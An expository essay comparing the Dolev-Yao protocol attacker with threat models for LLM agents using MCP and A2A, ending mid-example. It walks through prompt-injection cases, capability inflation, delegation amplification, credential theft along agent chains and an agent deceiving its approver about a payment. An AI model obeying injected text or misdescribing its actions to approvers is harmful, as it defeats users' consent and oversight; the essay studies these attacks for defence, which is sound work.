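# Defining attackers on AI systems by the algorithms they may use, and the limits of the Dolev-Yao model

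## Attackers defined by what they can compute

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can compute. Designers of secure systems need one because a system can be secure against one attacker and not another. A thief with a drill may quickly open a safe that would resist a crowbar. Someone who sends a secret over a public network has to consider strangers who can read the message in transit, and perhaps strangers who can also change it, delay it or replace it with a forgery.

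In 1983 the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao defined an attacker mathematically by listing the operations it may apply to messages. The attacker may combine these operations in any order and any number of times, but may do nothing else. Under this definition, known as the Dolev-Yao model, the question of whether an attack exists has a definite answer, which a computer can often find. The model became the usual starting point for checking cryptographic protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which two parties share a secret or prove their identities to each other.

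People who defend AI systems also have to specify what attackers may do, but it is much less clear whether a list of permitted operations would help them. The central part of an AI system has learned its behaviour from data, answers with some randomness and reads ordinary language, and it is not obvious what a list of operations on ordinary language would contain.

### What a threat model can restrict

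A threat model can limit an attacker's access, its knowledge, its resources, or the algorithms it may run. These limits are distinct, though people often confuse them. For example, suppose two thieves each have a stolen bank card. Both can reach a cash machine (access), have the same file of leaked PINs (knowledge), and get three tries (resources). One may only type PINs drawn at random from the file, while the other may count the entries first and start with the most common. The second thief is far more likely to guess the right PIN, even though the two differ only in the algorithm they may run. An attacker's capability class is the set of algorithms that the threat model allows it to run.

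Published threat models for AI mostly specify the attacker's access and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists kinds of access under the heading "capabilities": control over the training data, the inputs, the model's parameters or its source code, or only the ability to send queries. It also distinguishes attackers by knowledge: white-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and grey-box attackers are in between. Resources appear mainly as measurements. For example, NIST notes that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

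A newer scheme, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), labels each attack by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. One algorithm, a search method called GCG, appears in its labels, but only as an example of an attack that needs white-box knowledge. Neither scheme includes a category for what the attacker may compute, although most of the theory in cryptography is about this.

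### The attacker of 1983

The setting is public-key encryption. Every user X has an encryption function E_X, which stands in a public directory, and a decryption function D_X, which only X knows. The two undo each other:

E_X D_X = D_X E_X = 1

Here 1 is the identity operation, which leaves a message unchanged. Operators act from right to left, so D_X E_X M means "encrypt M for X, then decrypt it", which gives M. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, also required that E_X(M) and the directory together reveal nothing about M, and that nobody can tamper with the directory.

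The Dolev-Yao model assumes perfect encryption, which no real scheme provides. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, gives the usual defence that no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, and that the analyst is looking for attacks that bypass the encryption.

The Dolev-Yao attacker can intercept any message on the network and read, alter or redirect it. It is also a legitimate user with its own keys, so it can start a conversation with anyone, and anyone can start one with it. Its only limit is that it cannot decrypt a message without the key. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (Syverson and Cervesato, 2001) calls this the standard attacker for formal analysis and points out that it is much stronger than the one usually assumed in work on secure distributed computing.

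Even so, protocols fall to it easily. In Example 1 of the 1983 paper, A wants to send a secret M to B and get an acknowledgement. A sends E_B(M), labelled as coming from A. B decrypts it and answers with E_A(M), so that A can check that the secret arrived intact. The attacker Z proceeds as follows:

1. Z intercepts A's message, which contains E_B(M).
2. Z sends the same E_B(M) to B, labelled as coming from Z.
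3. B follows the protocol, decrypts the text, encrypts M for the apparent sender and returns E_Z(M).
4. Z applies D_Z and reads M.

*On the Security of Ping-Pong Protocols* (Dolev, Even and Karp, 1982) adds that Z, now holding M, can also send A the expected acknowledgement, so that A suspects nothing.

In operators, the whole attack is one line:

D_Z (E_Z D_B) E_B M = M

The pair in brackets is B's reply. Z never had D_B and never broke any encryption. B applied D_B for Z because the protocol requires B to do so for any sender. An honest user who answers messages in a fixed way therefore gives the attacker one more operation to use. This is the paper's central idea and the one that matters most for any comparison with AI.

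Dolev and Yao therefore gave the attacker Z three sets of operators. They worked first with cascade protocols, in which users do nothing to a message except encrypt and decrypt it. Write α₁, α₂, … for the strings of operators that the initiator of a conversation applies at successive turns, and β₁, β₂, … for those that the responder applies. The attacker's operators are then:

- Σ₁(Z), its own operations: every user's public E, and its private D_Z;
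- Σ₂, the initiators' later steps: α_i(A, B) for all pairs of users A and B and every i ≥ 2;
- Σ₃, the responders' steps: β_i(A, B) for all pairs of users A and B and every i ≥ 1.

To use an operator from Σ₃, the attacker opens a conversation with B in A's name, sends any text P where the protocol expects a message, and receives β_i(A, B)P. To use one from Σ₂, it has to wait until A writes to B, then replace B's answer with P. The definition is deliberately pessimistic in including Σ₂, because A may never write to B.

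A protocol is insecure if applying some finite string γ of these operators to one of its messages recovers the plaintext M. Formally, let N_i(X, Y) be the string of operators applied to M in the i-th message between X and Y. The protocol is insecure if, for some γ and i, repeatedly cancelling adjacent pairs E_A D_A and D_A E_A reduces γN_i(X, Y) to the empty string.

There are infinitely many strings γ to try, so the definition alone does not settle any case. The paper's first theorem does. Write lt(π) for the set of operators that occur in a string π after all cancellations. A cascade protocol is secure if and only if both of these hold:

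- lt(α₁(X, Y)) contains E_X or E_Y;
- D_X ∈ lt(α_i(X, Y)) implies E_X ∈ lt(α_i(X, Y)) for every i ≥ 2, and D_Y ∈ lt(β_i(X, Y)) implies E_Y ∈ lt(β_i(X, Y)) for every i ≥ 1.

The opening message must carry some encryption, and no user may apply their own decryption function in a reply without also applying their own encryption function. The second condition is called balance. Example 1 fails it because B's reply, E_X D_Y, contains D_Y but not E_Y.

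For the proof, suppose some reply contains D_Y without E_Y. When Z is the other party, Z can undo everything else in that reply, using D_Z to undo E_Z and the public E_Y to undo any extra D_Y. Z can therefore process what it sends and what it gets back so that the net effect is D_Y alone. All users follow the same protocol, so Z can get D_X from X in the same way and remove the layers around M one at a time. In the other direction, Dolev and Yao showed that if every reply is balanced, then every string the attacker can assemble, however long, is balanced for every honest user. Exposing M would require a string that contains D_Y but not E_Y, so the attacker cannot do it.

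A second theorem shows that in a secure cascade protocol, if the receiver can decode M, the sender cannot recover M by decrypting the reply. The acknowledgement that A wanted in Example 1 is therefore impossible with encryption and decryption alone. The same argument rules out an authentication exchange that Diffie and Hellman had suggested.

Putting names inside the encryption fixes this. In Example 2, A sends E_B(MA), where MA is the secret with A's name attached, and B answers with E_A(MB). If Z forwards A's message under its own name, B decrypts it, finds "A" where "Z" should be, and stops. Z cannot change the name without decrypting the message. Dolev and Yao proved this protocol secure in their model.

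Adding a layer of encryption can make a safe protocol breakable, as Example 3 shows. A sends E_B(E_B(M)A), with an extra layer around the secret M, and B answers with E_A(E_A(M)B). Suppose Z holds any text of the form E_A(P). Z attaches its own name, encrypts the result with A's public key, and sends E_A(E_A(P)Z) to A as the start of a new conversation. A decrypts it, finds Z's name in the right place, decrypts the inner layer too, and replies with E_Z(E_Z(P)A), which Z can fully decrypt. Because the name now sits outside a layer of encryption, Z can add its own name without knowing what is inside, and so can get A to decrypt anything encrypted with A's key. Z does this twice to B's reply. The first round yields E_A(M)B, Z removes the B, and the second round yields M.

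That is hard to spot by reading the protocol, which is a good reason to check protocols with an algorithm. For protocols with names, Dolev and Yao gave an algorithm whose running time grows as n⁸, where n is the length of the protocol. Dolev and colleagues reduced this to n³, so doubling the length multiplies the work by 8 instead of 256. They also showed that a group of colluding attackers can do no more than a single attacker. Both algorithms rely on the simplicity of the rules, each of which only deletes a pair of neighbouring symbols. Dolev and Yao noted that with arbitrary rewriting rules the underlying problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. Listing the permitted operations therefore doesn't guarantee a usable theory, because the operations must also interact in ways simple enough for an algorithm to analyse.

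The last part of the 1983 paper changes the capability class by considering an impatient attacker, who starts conversations but never waits for others to start them, and so cannot use Σ₂. For cascade protocols, the balance condition then applies only to the responder's steps. If only a later step by the initiator is unbalanced, a patient attacker can break the protocol but an impatient one cannot, even though both have the same keys and unlimited time.

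### Closure

Protocol analysts now use a somewhat different form of the model. *Computational Soundness for Standard Assumptions of Formal Cryptography* (Herzog, 2004) sets out a compact version, in which messages are formal expressions. The simplest are names, keys and nonces (random numbers that a user generates for a single run of a protocol). Two operations build larger messages: enc(K, M) encrypts M with the public key K, and pair(M, N) joins two messages together.

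Herzog's first assumption is that these expressions form a free algebra, a set in which each message can arise in exactly one way. For example, enc(K, M) can be produced only by encrypting M with K, and two expressions that are written differently always represent different messages. On a real network, different expressions may produce the same bit string.

Now let S be the set of messages the attacker has seen. Its closure C[S] is the smallest set that satisfies these rules, where K⁻¹ is the private key that matches K:

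- C[S] contains S, together with everyone's name and public key, the private keys of any participants the attacker has corrupted, and the nonces it generates itself;
- if enc(K, M) and K⁻¹ are in C[S], so is M;
- if M and K are in C[S], so is enc(K, M);
- if pair(M, N) is in C[S], so are M and N;
- if M and N are in C[S], so is pair(M, N).

The central assumption of the model is that an attacker who knows S can produce the messages in C[S] and no others.

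The 1983 model treated honest users' replies as operators the attacker could apply. In this version, the attacker sits in the middle of the network and exchanges messages with honest users. Each reply is added to S, so the closure grows during the run. Every message the attacker sends must be in the closure of what it has received so far.

For example, suppose A starts a run with the attacker, taking it for an ordinary correspondent, and sends enc(K_Z, pair(A, N)), where N is a fresh nonce and K_Z is the attacker's public key. The attacker knows the matching private key, so pair(A, N) is in the closure. B's public key K_B is also in the closure, so the attacker can build enc(K_B, pair(A, N)), a valid opening message to B in A's name. If A had encrypted the original message with K_B instead, the attacker could have forwarded it but not extracted N.

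That derivation is the first step of an attack that lets the attacker impersonate A to B. Lowe found the attack with an automatic checker in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, after the protocol had gone unbroken for 17 years. Lowe fixed the protocol by adding B's name to one message and proved the new version secure in the same model. Interest in this work made the method standard.

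Such a proof can still miss an attack. *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs* (Backes and Schunter, 2006) describes a protocol in which a customer's software agent visits a series of shops and collects signed offers, each chained to the one before, so that no shop can alter earlier offers unnoticed. A researcher had proved this property with a theorem prover and a Dolev-Yao attacker, but the property was false. A dishonest shop can send out its own agent, collect fresh signed offers from the same shops, and paste them into the customer's chain. The attack works every time and involves no code-breaking. The dishonest shop uses the other shops to produce signatures, much as Z used B for decryption in Example 1, and the rules in that particular proof did not include this possibility.

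Backes and Schunter concluded that the model is excellent for finding flaws but weaker for proving protocols secure. An attack found in the model always works on the real protocol, but a proof covers only the attacker capabilities written into the model. As a short-term remedy, they proposed that analysts check each new protocol against a growing catalogue of these capabilities. Their reading of the episode seems fair, though they also say that a Dolev-Yao model with one more rule would have caught the flaw.

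### The efficient attacker

Cryptographers also use a computational model, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker may run any efficient algorithm, rather than only operations from a fixed list. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may make random choices and that its number of steps is bounded by some polynomial in the security parameter η. This parameter corresponds roughly to the length of the keys.

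An attacker with this much freedom can always guess, and will sometimes guess right, so security has to be defined in terms of probability. Herzog explains the basic definition, semantic security, as a game. A tester generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The tester picks a random bit b, encrypts m_b, and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses b. Random guessing would win half the time, so the scheme is secure if every efficient attacker wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

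A function f(η) is "negligible" if, for every polynomial q, f(η) ≤ 1/q(η) once η is large enough. For example, an attacker who makes η³ random guesses at a key of η bits succeeds with probability about η³/2^η. This is roughly one in 2¹⁰⁷ at η = 128, and it is negligible because it eventually falls below 1/q(η) for every polynomial q. The function 1/η¹⁰ is about one in 2⁷⁰ at η = 128, but it is not negligible, because it stays larger than 1/η¹¹ as η grows. The definition concerns how fast the probability falls as keys get longer, so it does not by itself guarantee security at any particular key length.

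The game also reveals an attack that the symbolic model misses. If encryption always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker can encrypt m₀ with the public key, compare the result with the ciphertext it was given, and win every time. Someone who knows that a secret is either "yes" or "no" can read it in the same way. Secure schemes therefore have to add fresh randomness to every encryption. The symbolic model omits this attack because neither the cancellation rules of 1983 nor the closure rules include a step for guessing a message, encrypting it and comparing the results.

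Proofs in the computational model work by reduction. The cryptographer shows how to turn any successful attacker into an efficient algorithm for a mathematical problem believed to be hard. For the ElGamal encryption scheme, the problem is to tell g^(ab) from a random group element, given only g, g^a and g^b. Such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as the problem is hard. Herzog describes these proofs as hand-crafted and hard to automate, while programs can search a symbolic model automatically. This difference led researchers to look for theorems that carry symbolic results over to the computational model.

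The Dolev-Yao attacker has unlimited time but only a short list of permitted operations, while the computational attacker can use any operation but has limited time. The computational attacker is therefore not simply the stronger of the two, though it is usually the more worrying in practice.

### Language models, agents and the attacks on them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes answers by making such predictions repeatedly. An AI agent is a program that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on its own towards a goal someone has set, for instance by searching the web, running code or sending email. Agents today are usually built around a language model.

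An agent that reads its owner's email is in some ways in B's position in Example 1, because strangers write to it and it responds. But B's response is E_X D_Y, two symbols that anyone can inspect for balance. A language model is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training and not from a written specification. Its response depends on billions of numbers set during training, and often on a random draw.

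NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold whatever the attacker's computing power, and that defences for AI systems are largely empirical as a result. The comparison with cryptography is a little unfair, because public-key encryption has no such proof either. Its security rests on problems that people only believe to be hard, although it does have reductions to those problems.

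An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the developer's restrictions on a model's output. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give them.

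The consequences are worse when the model can act. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a successful jailbreak of an agent lets the attacker use all the agent's tools, including any that run code or move files, for as long as the session lasts. With prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user can attack it by writing something that the agent will later read.

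## Adding language-model attacks to the Dolev-Yao attacker

The most direct way to extend the Dolev-Yao model to AI agents is to keep the 1983 attacker and add to its list of operations. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) keep the attacker's control of the network and add three powers that exploit the way agents work. *InterSAGE* (2026), a design for communication between agents with different owners, lets the Dolev-Yao attacker also take over an agent's program, for instance by prompt injection, but not extract the agent's private key.

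Agents increasingly reach tools and other agents through published protocols, and analysts already have software that searches protocols for attacks. Adding prompt injection to the Dolev-Yao attacker as one more rule is appealing because that software could then search for attacks that use it.

### The protocols that connect agents

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way for programs built around a language model to use outside tools and data. An MCP server offers a list of tools, such as "fetch this web page" or "read this file". The agent's host program calls a tool by name and puts the result into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain in *A2ABreak* that connecting N applications to M tools takes N × M connectors without a standard, one for each pair, and N + M with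 a standard.

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents with each other, often across organisations. A remote agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its identity, skills, address and login requirements. A client agent reads the card, logs in and sends a task. The remote agent may pause to ask for more information or credentials before it returns a result. It may delegate part of the task to a third agent. The client cannot see how the remote agent does any of this.

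Much of this traffic is as regular as the protocols of the 1980s, with fixed message fields and a small number of states for each party. Lotfi and colleagues reduced the whole A2A specification to a machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. Symbolic tools are good at answering the security question, which is whether some order of messages leads to a bad state. Tamarin, one of the main tools, takes rules for the honest parties and the attacker and tries to prove a property for any number of runs. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson note in *AutoTam* (2026) that the general problem is undecidable, so Tamarin has to rely on heuristics.

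Zheng and Zhang instead used TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the actions that may change them. Its checker, TLC, visits every reachable state of a small version of the system and tests whether a condition, called an invariant, holds in each. If the invariant fails, TLC returns the steps that led to the failure, which Zheng and Zhang could replay against real software. Their models have only two or three agents and two capabilities, so finding no violation in them doesn't rule one out in a larger system.

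### Three new powers

A capability, in this literature, is a permission or a function that an agent can use, such as reading a calendar. Zheng and Zhang added these powers to the network attacker:

- Prompt injection, in this case through a tool's output.
- Capability inflation: the attacker forges or exaggerates the description of what a tool or agent can do, and so gains access it should not have.
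- Delegation amplification: an agent that has received a capability from another passes it on beyond the scope of the original grant.

To turn these into TLA+, they first extracted every clause of the specifications that affects behaviour or trust. For MCP, they found 37 such clauses in eight documents. They recorded whether each clause was an obligation, a recommendation or an option, and then wrote down who acts, under what conditions, and which variables change. Every action in the model has one of three labels. Protocol actions are steps that the specification permits, environment actions are accidents such as an expiring credential, and attacker actions are the powers listed above.

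The labels show whether a violation needs an attacker, and some violations do not. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, describes an MCP trace with no attack in which a session opens and closes but its credential keeps working.

The invariants come from eleven principles that Zheng and Zhang think any agent protocol should satisfy. Some translate easily into formulas:

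- Delegation: delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A], so A can give B only capabilities that A had.
- Credentials: session_state[s] = CLOSED ⇒ credentials[s] = REVOKED.
- Audit: audit_count ≥ msg_count, so every message leaves a record.

Another principle, prompt integrity, forbids outside input from changing the system's instructions. The rest cover identity, proof of capabilities, consent, safe defaults, message format, session handling and the safety of protocols used together. The two papers applied the principles to MCP, A2A and three less common protocols, and to models in which a bridge program joins two protocols.

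| | Zheng and Zhang | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among 55 pairs of protocol and principle | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on real software | 42 | 80 |
| Models of combined protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Conditions violated in those models | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

Some of these 33 or 35 failures are missing protections that the analysts wanted, rather than bugs. A2A, for example, fails the delegation principle because its specification sets no limits on delegation. MCP's failure on prompt integrity is more serious by the protocol's own standard, because its specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs. When Zheng and colleagues sent five injection texts through the reference software, all five came out unchanged.

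The drop in the failure rate from 20 of 21 to 30 of 43 doesn't mean that combined protocols became safer either. Twelve of the 43 conditions are positive controls, such as checking that a bridge does not invent a login. If all twelve hold, 30 of the other 31 fail.

The counts also depend on how the analysts read the documents. In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang described a protocol called ANP as a vague white paper about negotiation. By June, Zheng and colleagues were using ANP to mean Agent Network Protocol and said it had the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five. Either the two papers cover different documents or the first reading was wrong. MCP has also changed since both analyses. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) cites a revision dated 28 July 2026.

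### A delegation trace

TLC's counterexample for delegation in A2A is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose A is a personal assistant that can read its owner's calendar and send email, B is a scheduling agent, and C is a travel agent. B and C have no capabilities of their own.

1. At the start, original_caps[A] = {read, send}, original_caps[B] and original_caps[C] are empty, and nobody has delegated anything.
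2. In a protocol action, A lends B the calendar, so delegation[A][B] = {read}. This is a subset of {read, send}, and the invariant holds.
3. In an attacker action, B gives C both capabilities, so delegation[B][C] = {read, send}. This is not a subset of original_caps[B], and the invariant fails.

The A2A specification has no rule that would stop the last step. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, likewise criticizes the lack of any mechanism to check an agent's authority when it delegates to another, or to limit what the second agent may do.

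But the invariant is stricter than its stated aim, which is only to stop agents from widening their grants. Suppose B had passed on only the calendar, exactly as A lent it. If original_caps never changes, as the name suggests, original_caps[B] is still empty and the invariant still fails. Taken literally, the formula forbids every re-delegation of a borrowed capability. Comparing what B passes on with everything B holds at that moment, including what it has borrowed, would fit the aim better. The trace above would fail that test too, because B never had permission to send email.

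*AGENTCAP* (2026) closes the gap with signed tokens. To delegate authority, an agent issues and signs a narrower version of its own token. The recipient of a request follows the chain of tokens back to the root, checking that each signature is valid, that each token is narrower than the one it came from, and that no link has been revoked. If B issued a token that included sending email, it would be wider than B's own, so the recipient would reject it as malformed, whether B was malicious, badly programmed or following injected instructions.

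Lotfi and colleagues show that delegation problems like this one can occur without a language model. Their attacker follows the A2A specification completely, with every optional safeguard switched on, and cannot use prompt injection. They still found eleven vulnerabilities, after manual review rejected four of the fifteen distinct candidates that an automated analysis had proposed.

One of the eleven is capability inflation, in which an agent advertises skills it does not have, receives confidential data for a task, and returns made-up results. Signing the Agent Card doesn't prevent this, because the signature proves who published the card but doesn't verify its claims.

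Another attack targets credentials. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to agent B, which passes it to agent C. The attacker controls B. C needs a login for an outside service and asks for one. The request travels back up the chain with no record of where it began, so to the user it looks like a request from A. If the user supplies the login, B can copy it before passing it to C.

Lotfi and colleagues used TLA+ or a similar tool, Alloy, to model both of these and a flaw that lets one client enter another's conversation. In each case, the checker found a violation despite A2A's existing protections, and the proposed fix removed it. They chose not to use ProVerif, a tool related to Tamarin, because it models a network attacker and theirs was a legitimate participant.

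Prompt injection is the only addition specific to language models. Capability inflation and delegation amplification are fairly ordinary protocol flaws that a dishonest company could exploit without AI. Symbolic tools handle these two well because a skill claim is a field in a message and a delegation is a set that a program can compare with another set.

### What the injection action assumes

A Dolev-Yao attacker can read an encrypted message only if it has the right key, and otherwise gets nothing from it. Prompt injection has no such rule. Injected text may steer the model, but a prompt-injection action alone doesn't define when this happens or what the model then does, so whoever writes the TLA+ specification has to decide both.

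Zheng and colleagues take their running example from a report by the security company Snyk. An agent with tools for reading local files and sending data out fetches a web page that contains hidden instructions. Suppose an analyst wants to check that no local file leaves the machine. After the page arrives, a leak takes two more tool calls, one to read the file and one to send it. The property therefore holds if the injection action allows the attacker one unwanted call, but fails if it allows two. If the action works only on unsanitised text and the system model includes a sanitising step, the property holds again, but only because the analyst has assumed a perfect filter. The agent and the protocol are the same in all three versions, and the MCP specification does not determine which version is right.

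In Zheng and Zhang's combined models, a true-or-false variable called bridge_compromised records whether a flaw in one protocol has tainted the bridge to another. For MCP and A2A, TLC found a trace in which unsanitised tool output taints the bridge, the bridge hands out more authority than the original grant allowed, and neither protocol's audit log fully records this. The trace is useful because it reveals a component that neither specification covers. But the modellers put in the step from "the bridge has read malicious text" to "the bridge gives away authority", and TLC could not have discovered it.

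The tests on real software also do not show how often a language model obeys malicious text. The proof-of-concept tests on MCP servers counted injection texts that passed through unsanitised. This shows that malicious text can reach a model, which few people doubt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they model the effects of content on the protocol and "not full LLM internals". Zheng and Zhang had hoped that separate labels for attacker actions would answer the objection that the modeller inserted the attacker. The labels make that assumption easy to find, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

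This weakens one of the best features of symbolic analysis. Backes and Schunter could say that an attack found in the model always works on the real protocol, but a trace with an injection step works only if the language model follows the injected instruction. The attacker may also need a long search to find wording that works. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) notes that Tamarin's symbolic attacker cannot perform arbitrary computations. An injection action either gives the attacker the result of that search without the computation or leaves it out.

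No operator describes a language model's reply the way E_X D_Y describes B's. For proofs, the cautious choice is to assume that a prompt-injected model may do anything its permissions allow, which comes close to giving the attacker full control of the model's behaviour. Any property proved under this assumption holds whatever the model does within those permissions.

### Proofs that leave the model out

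Defenders of symbolic analysis can reply that such properties are the ones worth proving, because they don't depend on what happened inside the agent. Whether a signature is valid, or a token is narrower than its parent, can be settled without knowing why the agent sent it.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proves a theorem of this sort about a system that adds agents to an organisation's existing access rules. Whenever the system authorises an agent to do something, some human has that permission, a valid chain of delegations runs from that human to the agent, and the scope and session are valid. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

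Enforcement can also be simple. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python that checks a signed token before every tool call, without consulting a language model. It blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against the default set-up, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent. Four scenarios are a small test, but the check is simple enough to inspect by hand.

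Other researchers have used Tamarin. In *AITH*, Chen (2026) verified five theorems about a protocol for delegating authority to agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that these proofs assume a Dolev-Yao attacker and that the protocol can revoke an agent's authority within a second. Jiang and colleagues analysed four payment protocols for agents, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and found inconsistencies across them.

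Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, make perhaps the best case for the reply. They studied how an agent asks for approval before it sends money or deletes files. In their design, a gateway on a separate machine turns the requested action into a fixed description and shows it on the user's phone. The phone signs a digest of that description, and the gateway carries out only the stored action. In their Tamarin model, the agent itself is the Dolev-Yao attacker and can choose every request and every word of explanation. They used Tamarin to prove that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that the gateway carries out an action only if the user approved that action.

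The second result needs three assumptions: the user decides from the gateway's description rather than the agent's explanation, only the phone's owner can register its key, and the approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. When Kodathala and colleagues dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. For example, if users rely on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to the attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice. Tamarin checked 53 statements about this design and several weaker designs, and each came out true or false as expected.

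Kodathala and colleagues also measured what happens when the first assumption does not always hold, using simulated approvers because they had no human subjects. With a simulated approver that compared what it saw with the task, attacks with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway did. With an approver that believed the agent's text whenever it was visible, these attacks succeeded 54% of the time in both cases. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks using the agent's description and 98% using the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The proof contains no probabilities, but one of its assumptions is about an approver who is sometimes wrong and may be a language model.

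Signatures also can't make a statement true. A lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie", as *PCM* (2026) puts it. *PCM* therefore takes the key away from the agent. A separate service signs records of the agent's tool calls, and the receiver checks the agent's claims against those records. This works for a claim such as "I issued the refund", but it is harder to see what record could show that the refund was a good idea.

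In AP2, an agent turns a shopper's request into signed mandates, first for the intention, then for the basket and then for the payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the signatures protect the transaction but not the reasoning that led to it. Suppose hidden text on a product page leads a shopping agent to choose a worse product within the shopper's budget, and the shopper approves the purchase. Every signature is valid and the agent has stayed within its authority, so none of the checks on identity or delegation would catch the manipulation. Signed records can still help in working out later what happened, and *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends its own records for that purpose, not for preventing prompt injection.

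## Letting the attacker control the model

A designer can make the worst-case assumption that once a language model has read untrusted content, the attacker decides what it does. This assumption replaces a rule for how the model responds to malicious text. Security then has to come from the ordinary software around the model, mainly a runtime monitor that allows or refuses each action the model requests.

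*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the fullest theory of this kind, for agents that plan before they read untrusted content. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a plan, which is a fixed list of tool calls and outputs. The language model then performs the steps that need it, such as summarising an email. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the monitor. An injection succeeds if the agent makes a call outside the plan or the injection corrupts a value the plan uses.

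### What counts as a leak

The classical definition of confidentiality is noninterference, which means that nothing the attacker sees may depend on the secret data. This is too strict for a useful agent. Suppose Alice's assistant replies to any emailed meeting request with her free times. An attacker who sends a request learns her free times, which violates noninterference even though Alice intended the assistant to share them. The usual remedy is declassification, a policy that specifies what the program may release. But someone has to write that policy for each task, and it doesn't describe what more an attacker can learn through an injection.

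Counting every obeyed injection as a breach doesn't work either. If the attacker uses an email to instruct the assistant to send Alice's free times and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what an honest request would have revealed.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. For a run r, let Sec(r) be the private data that the agent reads, Act(r) the content the attacker supplied, and Obs(r) what the attacker saw. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

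Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

In other words, the attacker did the same thing both times and can tell the two secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak (σ₁, σ₂), two runs of the reference agent with the same starting memories and trusted inputs also leak (σ₁, σ₂). The attacker content must be the same in both reference runs, but it may differ from the attacker content in the agent's runs. Alice's assistant passes because an honest meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same free times. The assistant fails if it also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, because no email makes the reference agent send it.

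Dongol and others first developed relative security for processors that run instructions speculatively, before determining whether the program needs them. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks used leaks that arose only from this speculation, so the natural comparison was with a processor that runs all instructions in order.

The definition can count an agent as relatively secure even if an injection makes it reveal more than the plan allows. Suppose the plan is to let an outsider email one guess at a four-digit PIN and to reply "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two PINs, the reference agent would reply differently to a guess that matches one of them. Yet following the plan would have revealed only whether one guess was right. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version, in which the reference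 agent's input must not depend on the secret. The agent fails this version because a fixed guess such as 1234 gets the same reply whether the PIN is 5555 or 6666.

### The attacker's choices

Dongol describes the model's response to untrusted content with two functions, a parser and an oracle, and lets the attacker choose both. The parser determines which content the model treats as an instruction. For an item of content v, parse(v) is either nothing or a pair (t, g), where t is a tool and g computes the call's arguments from everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. The oracle determines at which steps the model obeys an instruction, and which of the items it has read it follows at each of those steps. The oracle depends only on how many steps have passed, so the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

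This gives the attacker an unusual capability class. Nothing limits the computation in g, but the attacker can act only through tool calls, and the monitor checks each one. The Dolev-Yao attacker could use only a list of operations on messages. Here the list consists of tools, and the wording of the malicious email no longer matters.

Defences that depend on the model's good behaviour fail immediately if the attacker controls the model. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted content and tells the model not to obey it. If different texts always look different after marking, the attacker can choose a parser that undoes the marking and then reads the instruction as before. Dongol proves that the agent leaks for every such marking. Spotlighting may still help a real model, but any benefit depends on an assumption about the model that can't be checked with this proof.

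The threat model's three axes are control of the model, observation and injection. Observation is what the attacker sees. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it, and a step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. Some attackers also see refused requests. Injection is what an instruction can do if the model follows it. The instruction can make a single tool call, run a whole program that may overwrite the agent's variables, or, if the model that reads the content has no tools, only falsify an answer.

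### The fence theorem

The simplest example is Leaky Summariser. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages.

1. The agent reads Alice's account number from a trusted source.
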